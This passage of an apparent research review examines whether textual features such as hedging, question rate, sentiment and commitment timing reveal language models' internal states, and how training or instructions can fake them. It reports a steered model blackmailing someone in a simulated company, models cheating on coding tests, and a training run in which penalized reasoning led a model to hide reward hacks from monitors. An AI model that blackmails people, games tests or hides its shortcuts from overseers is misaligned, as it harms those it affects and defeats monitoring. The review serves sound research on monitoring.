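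The study came closest to measuring changes in direction by counting contrast words such as "but" and "however", but their frequency did not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Explanations of correct labels had 1.63 per 100 words and explanations of wrong labels had 1.74. Causal words such as "because" were more common with correct labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. But if an explanation has 20 words, that is about one causal word in every 28 explanations compared with one in every 42, which is too rare to help anyone judge a single label.

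Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a label was right from the explanation that came with it. It had an F1 score of 0.83 for recognizing correct labels, and its predictions were right 81.1% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.830 to 0.854 for F1, but its results show that 0.854 is the recall, the share of correct labels that the classifier recognized.

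The classifier used only the words in each explanation, without a separate measure of length or hedging, so it can't show which of those two is more useful. It may also have learned which labels are generally reliable, since an explanation that contains "verbatim" is probably about restating, and some labels are much easier for models to get right than others. The random split into training and test data may also be a problem, because the four models labeled the same lessons and their explanations of the same sentence could have ended up in both sets.

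One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret hedging. In explaining a wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues read this as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But the phrase describes an idea about a floating object that came up in the lesson, and the explanation contains no doubt about the label. Counting the word "might" doesn't distinguish a model's uncertainty about its answer from uncertainty in the material it describes.

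### What a sentiment score leaves out

In emotional support, the order of the sentences in a reply can matter as much as its tone. Suppose someone writes that their dog has died, and a model replies, "Losing a dog hurts, and missing him makes sense. How long did you have him? Some people find that planting a tree helps." Another model writes the same three sentences in reverse order. The second reply sounds colder because it gives advice before it acknowledges the loss.

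| Measure | Validation first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 23 | 23 |
| Sentiment, from a word list | same | same |
| Sentences that ask something | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Ratio of validations to questions | 1 | 1 |
| Onset of validation | 0 | 0.61 |

A program that scores individual words and averages them will always give the two replies the same score, because they contain the same words. Question rate describes how a text is organized, but it is also the same for both replies. To separate them, a feature has to describe the part of the organization that changed. Only the onset score of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk does this. In the second reply, 14 of the 23 words come before the validation.

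A model that reads the whole reply and rates its tone might detect the difference, but it could make other mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that sarcasm can reverse the sentiment of a sentence without changing its wording, and that politeness can hide strong feeling. Customer support, therapy and informal chat can also share a warm tone while serving different purposes.

The sentiment swing used by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also captures shape because it depends on order. A trace that starts gloomy and ends cheerful gets the opposite sign from one that does the reverse. On Omni-MATH, the swing was at least somewhat related to accuracy, but it also varied with the model's style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces tended to become more cheerful and DeepSeek-R1's slightly more negative, although the two models were about equally accurate. An upbeat ending from Claude is therefore weak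 evidence that its answer is right.

### Steering a model towards desperation

A more direct way to test whether a measure reveals a model's state is to induce a state and see whether the measure changes. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes and criticizes the best-known experiment of this kind, a 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

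*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how the team computed a vector for each emotion. They collected short stories in which a character felt that emotion, recorded the model's activations as it read them, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average for the other emotions' stories. The result, called an emotion vector, is a direction they could use to steer the model.

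They then placed the model in a simulated company where it could blackmail someone. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when they strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one, and 0% when they steered in the opposite direction. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?*, the model was an early version of Claude that Anthropic never released, and its blackmail included a threat to reveal an extramarital affair.

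The team found a similar effect in programming tasks with tests that the model could pass only by cheating. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers in an unrealistically short time. The Decoder reports that the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, until it found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Strengthening that vector made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common.

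These results show that changing a model's internal state can greatly change what it does, but not which features of its text would reveal that state. Goldenberg and Gross report how often the steered model resorted to blackmail but not how emotional its messages sounded. If the messages sounded calm, a sentiment score would have missed the change. Even blackmail would be limited evidence of the induced state. It occurred in 72% of steered runs and 22% of ordinary ones, so seeing it would multiply the odds that a run was steered by only about 3.3.

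Another result suggests that sentiment is the wrong thing to measure here. According to Williams, steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. A sentiment score puts happiness and sadness at opposite ends of its scale, so someone relying on it would expect them to have opposite effects. A measure that only distinguishes positive from negative also can't separate sadness from desperation, although the two changed the model's behavior in opposite directions.

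### Whether these states are emotions

Anthropic's researchers call the states "functional emotions". They claim only that the representations influence Claude's behavior somewhat as emotions influence people, not that Claude feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross think that even this goes too far. They object partly that each emotion vector is a consistent pattern, whereas brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. The same emotion looks different in different people and situations. They conclude that the vectors probably represent the concept of desperation, much as a reader of a novel understands that a character is desperate. This objection depends on a particular view of human emotion, and a machine might have a more uniform version of emotion.

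The model also uses the same vectors for itself and for others, so a strong "desperate" reading could mean that it is representing someone else's desperation. Williams notes that the vector that leads the model to write a fearful reply also becomes active when the model predicts a fearful message from the user. Text measures have the same weakness, since a desperate speech in a story doesn't reveal the state of the model that wrote it.

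Williams also argues that negative feelings normally motivate an animal to escape or stop something, and that the steering experiments did not test for this systematically. The states could be closer to preferences, judgments or role-play than to feelings.

These objections concern what to call the states and don't cast doubt on the blackmail rates. A researcher can study how a state affects text without deciding whether it is an emotion, but the label affects what the researcher expects to find. If the state is like human fear, it should narrow the options the model considers and make it decide sooner, but there is less reason to expect this if the state only represents a concept.

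### Shape under an induced state

We found no study that measured question rate, option breadth or commitment timing while a model was in an induced emotional state.

Several studies looked at tone. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model along a line from joy to anger, and three raters who didn't know which texts were which all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but the text steered towards anger was mostly garbled profanity, so a question rate calculated from it would mean very little.

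*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested. Its main evidence is that activation of the target emotion increased. Steering itself changes the activations, so the increase is a useful check that the method works but is little evidence about the text.

Other researchers have changed a shape feature by inducing a state that isn't clearly an emotion. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. They recorded its average activations on runs that ended at the penalty and subtracted the average for other runs. Steering with the resulting vector made the model refuse more requests, express less confidence, and backtrack. On school mathematics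 problems, it interrupted sound reasoning with one "Wait" after another and announced mistakes it hadn't made.

*How's it going?*, a post about the same work, reports that the vector had these effects even on a model that had never been trained on the maze. The maze training therefore can't have created the state, which seems to be something like a running estimate of how well things are going.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar state in Qwen3-8B. They looked for a direction that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. When they steered the model towards "likely", it corrected itself less. This is good evidence that self-correction partly depends on the model's state.

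Neither result shows that shape is a better guide than sentiment or length. Han and colleagues' vector also made the model's answers more negative in tone, so a sentiment score might have detected the state just as well. *The Value Axis* reports that steering also made the model's explanations shorter, so at least some of the drop in self-correction could be due to length.

It is also doubtful that these states count as emotions. Han and colleagues report that their penalty vector aligns with negative emotion concepts, but Williams notes that the match was weak. The cosine similarity between the maze axis and the main positive-to-negative dimension of the emotion vectors was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

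The closest evidence on option breadth is still Yang and colleagues' finding that models kept more options open after bad news about a plan. The models may only have been responding to unfamiliar text.

A proper test could take its measures from Goldenberg and Gross's main objection. They argue that emotions reorganize how a person thinks by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that nothing similar happens in Claude because it performs the same fixed computation for every token. But a model can vary how many tokens it writes and how many alternatives it considers before it settles on an answer. Narrower attention should therefore appear as lower option breadth, and faster decisions as earlier commitment.

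A researcher could steer an open reasoning model towards desperation, towards calm and in a random direction of equal strength, on the same questions. Forced-answer tests would show when each run settled on an answer, and repeated continuations would show how many answers were still open. The researcher would need to keep the steering weak enough for the text to stay coherent, and to check the forced answers for bias, since steering might favor one option regardless of the reasoning. The researcher could then score the same traces for length and sentiment, and test whether the shape features identify the steered runs more accurately than those scores do.

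## What happens when the features are targeted or faked

Even if a shape feature reliably identified steered runs, it would remain useful only while it tracked the model's state. Training can break that link by rewarding or penalizing the feature directly, or by changing it as a side effect. A writer can also break it by imitating or hiding a style on request.

### A penalty on written reasoning

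Google has published a clear example of direct pressure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

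| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The word count therefore also overstated how much open discussion of shortcuts had declined.

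In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs.

### Rewarding questions or alternatives

Google penalized a sign of bad behavior. A developer might instead reward a sign of good behavior, such as asking questions or considering alternatives. Google's result suggests that the model could then learn to produce the sign without the state that used to go with it, though the run did not test this.

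Suppose a model asks a question in 30% of runs when it is undecided and in 10% when it has settled on an answer. A question then triples the odds that the model is undecided. If a developer rewards every question, the rates might rise to 90% and 80%. A question would then multiply the odds by only about 1.1, which makes it almost useless as evidence of the model's state.

Rewarding a model for offering alternatives could have a similar effect. A model that has already settled on cloud storage for the photographs could add "a drive or an album would also work" to every reply. This would triple the number of options in each reply without changing what the model recommends.

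The result depends on what is rewarded. Li, Wu and Meng's reward for clarifying questions depends on whether the user's response makes the correct answer more probable, so a question that draws out no useful information gets no reward. A reward based on a simple count would reward such questions too. Training with Li, Wu and Meng's reward could even strengthen the link between questions and missing information.

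### Changes that nobody aimed for

Training can also change a feature that no reward targets. For example, rewarding a small model for correct answers and formatting led it to question itself, and preference training seems to have made other models ask fewer questions.

These side effects are harder to anticipate than the effects of a direct reward, because reading the reward rules won't reveal them. They can also invalidate a threshold. For example, a researcher might flag replies as undecided when more than 15% of their sentences are questions. If the next version of the model usually writes 20% of its sentences as questions, the rule will flag many ordinary replies.

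Subtracting the new usual rate fixes this only if the feature still varies with the model's state as before. That relationship can also change, just as it differed between two Qwen3-4B models, where acknowledged doubt was a sign of error in the chat model but not in the reasoning model. After each update, a researcher therefore has to recalculate the average and test the feature again against independent evidence of the state.

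### People who hid their style

Research on human writers provides the best evidence about deliberate faking. In 2006, Kacmarcik and Gamon used the Federalist Papers to test how much a writer would have to change to fool a standard authorship method. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), changing 14 words per 1,000 was enough, which is 28 words in a 2,000-word essay.

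That figure applies to someone who knows which words the method counts. It may also be too low. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) point out in *Adversarial Stylometry* that Kacmarcik and Gamon altered the counts and not the essays themselves. A real writer would have to make the changes without spoiling the sentences.

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 participants online, who each submitted at least 6,500 words of their existing formal prose. Each participant then wrote about 500 words describing their neighborhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. Next, they read an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and wrote a second passage of about the same length, describing their day in his style. The whole task took about an hour on average.

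The researchers trained three authorship methods on the existing prose and tested them on the new passages. Disguise reduced two of the methods to about chance. The third, which used 557 features, including the rates of 403 function words, stayed above chance. Imitation was also effective, with up to 67% of the passages wrongly attributed to McCarthy. The method with 557 features was generally half as likely as the others to make that mistake.

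Participants said they had hidden their style by using shorter sentences and less descriptive words, and sentence length and word length were indeed among the features that changed most. Writers can easily notice and control both. The large feature set was more resistant to disguise, which might mean that people find function words harder to control, but the study didn't test those words separately.

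### The missing control group

Brennan and colleagues compared the disguised passages with the participants' existing prose, so the two differed in topic and task as well as in whether the participants were trying to disguise their style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, conclude that this may have exaggerated the effect of disguise. They repeated the experiment with new participants and added a control group.

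In the study's 2022 preprint, all participants described their neighborhood and were randomly assigned to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or do neither. With ten possible authors, the usual method correctly attributed 40% of the ordinary descriptions and about 20% of the disguised or imitative ones. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

Disguise therefore removed about two thirds of the method's advantage over guessing. A change of topic also lowered accuracy by itself. The method's accuracy was 40% on the control group, compared with 83% when the researchers tested it on Brennan and colleagues' collection of existing prose, where it had to choose among 45 authors.

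Imitation fooled the main method more effectively than disguise in the original study, but disguise did better in the replication. Neither ranking is secure, because the new groups had only 27 people for disguise and 17 for imitation, and the imitation task was different.

A study of models needs the same kind of control. If a researcher tells a model to hide its uncertainty and also changes the task, a drop in hedging could come from either change. The proper comparison is the same task without the instruction.

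### Detecting a disguise

Disguising a text may leave detectable traces. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a test in which a program correctly identified five of six deceptive texts and 22 of 28 honest ones. Six deceptive texts are too few for a reliable estimate, and false alarms would be a problem even if the rates are right. If one text in 20 were deceptive, then in every 1,000 texts the program would flag about 42 of the 50 deceptive ones and about 204 honest ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be correct.

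*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) notes that disguising one's writing by hand is laborious. Software can do it automatically, most simply by translating the text into another language and back. Brennan and colleagues found that this method was not very effective and often damaged the meaning. In the replication, which used newer translation software, it worked about as well as imitation and usually preserved the meaning.

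More sophisticated tools revise a text repeatedly until it fools an authorship classifier. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) explains that several need access to the classifier they target. At least one such tool stops working well if the owner retrains the classifier on disguised texts.

Reinforcement learning against a shape feature gives a model something similar to that access, because training scores each response and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the comparison holds, a feature developers use only for testing should be harder to fake than one that determines the reward. Retraining a detector may help for a while, but developers can then train the model against the new detector.

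### Models imitating famous writers

Models can adopt a style much faster than people, but they copy some parts of it better than others. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate the poets Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and the politicians Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Each model wrote 300 poems for each poet and 3,000 tweets for each politician. The prompts gave only the writer's name and a topic.

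The models were best at matching readability scores, which depend mainly on word and sentence length. GPT-4o's Whitman poems did not differ significantly from the originals on any of the three readability scores that Alsadhan used. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Pro's Wordsworth poems.

Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the words are to another language model, was the most useful feature for recognizing the imitations. Obama's tweets had a median of 63.8, compared with 17.9 to 27.6 for the three models. The difference was less consistent for the poems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost exactly matched both poets' medians, but not the spread of their scores. The middle half of the scores spanned 48.8 points for Whitman's poems and 22.6 for Claude's imitations of them.

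This suggests testing for faked shape features by comparing their spread as well as their average. A model told to ask as many questions as a human teacher could match the teacher's average by asking one in every reply, while the teacher might ask none for several turns and then three at once. This test has not been tried on questions, and a model with examples to copy might match the spread too.

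Alsadhan generated the texts between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 can imitate a style. Differences in topic may also confound the comparison of tweets. The models wrote only about economics and healthcare, so if the real tweets covered more subjects, that could explain some of the real tweets' greater variety.

### Length and tone as targets

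Measures of volume are at least as easy to manipulate as measures of shape. The best-known case is automated rankings in which one model judges other models' answers. These judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can improve a model's score by making its answers wordier.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that was popular in 2023 and 2024, had this problem. It reported how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. In 2024 its developers tested the effect of length by telling one model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. They then corrected for length with a statistical model that can be simplified to

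log odds of winning = difference in quality + b × difference in length

The correction estimates b from many comparisons, then calculates what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length.

| Instruction to the same model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

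The correction reduced the gap between the concise and detailed versions from 41 percentage points to about 10. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a concise answer can leave out useful information.

People's votes have a similar bias. In 2024 Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which adjusts for length, headings, lists and bold text in much the same way. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with about 0.03 or less for each of the other features. The site made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

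A ranking could adjust for closing offers or the number of options in the same way. But an adjustment removes only the effects of features someone thought to include, and it can remove real quality along with them. If people prefer replies with more options because the options are useful, controlling for their number would penalize a helpful model.

A model can also shift sentiment easily, by adding "Great question!" to any reply, but matching a particular tone is harder. On a scale where higher scores are more positive, Obama's tweets had a median of 20.2, while GPT-4o's imitations had a median of 96.7. Alsadhan describes a consistent positivity bias, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's imitations of Trump scored 3.2, well below the 20.2 of Trump's own tweets. Alsadhan suggests that training on human feedback causes the bias, but the study didn't compare models before and after that training, so the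 cause is only a guess.

### The cost of faking each feature

The table lists features from easiest to hardest to fake. A feature is harder to fake when a writer must give up more effort or quality to change it while the underlying state stays the same. The last column shows whether experiments have found that the feature can be changed in this way. The order is based on reasoning, because none of these experiments compared all the features.

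| Feature | What a fake requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question rate | one extra sentence, or just a question mark | tested with instructions |
| Length | more or fewer words | tested |
| Tone and hedging | different wording | tested |
| Options named in a reply | extra items in a list | argued |
| Textual commitment | moving the sentence that states the choice | argued |
| Abandoned branches and checks | invented detours in the reasoning | partly tested |
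| Breadth across samples | different answers in separate runs | partly tested |
| Preference in a forced-answer test | a different answer at each cut but the same final answer | argued |

The first five features can be changed by altering only the visible text. Instructions alone greatly changed how often GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions and how much three commercial models hedged. Neither experiment checked whether the models' underlying uncertainty also changed, so they show that the text is easy to change but not that the new text misrepresented that uncertainty.

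Faking a reasoning trace should reduce a model's accuracy more, because the model continues from whatever it has written. A small reasoning model became less accurate when it was told to express doubt constantly. If nobody checks when a model reached its answer, it could avoid some of this loss by solving the problem first and adding fake detours afterwards.

A feature may also be easier for some models to fake than for others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, according to the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

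Breadth across samples is harder to fake within a single response, because separate runs have to reach different answers. Raising the temperature is an easy way to add variety, but it can also reduce quality. If a question has only one right answer, some of a model's distinct answers must be wrong, but on an open question such as where to store photographs, the model could choose randomly among good options with very little loss of quality.

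The forced-answer test is last because adding a sentence to the final reply can't change a preference measured earlier. But a sentence in the reasoning that endorses another answer can change the preference, as it often did in the maze experiment. A model that wrote such sentences to appear undecided would risk switching to the wrong answer.

If a developer rewarded models for settling late, a model might learn an easier method, which is to give a wrong answer whenever its reasoning was cut short and the right answer whenever it finished normally. Its forced answers might then stay poor for most of the trace and suddenly become accurate at the end. Probes could check for this by testing whether the activations already contained the final answer at the earlier cuts. None of the forced-answer experiments trained a model to defeat the test, so the test's place at the bottom of the table is the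 least certain.
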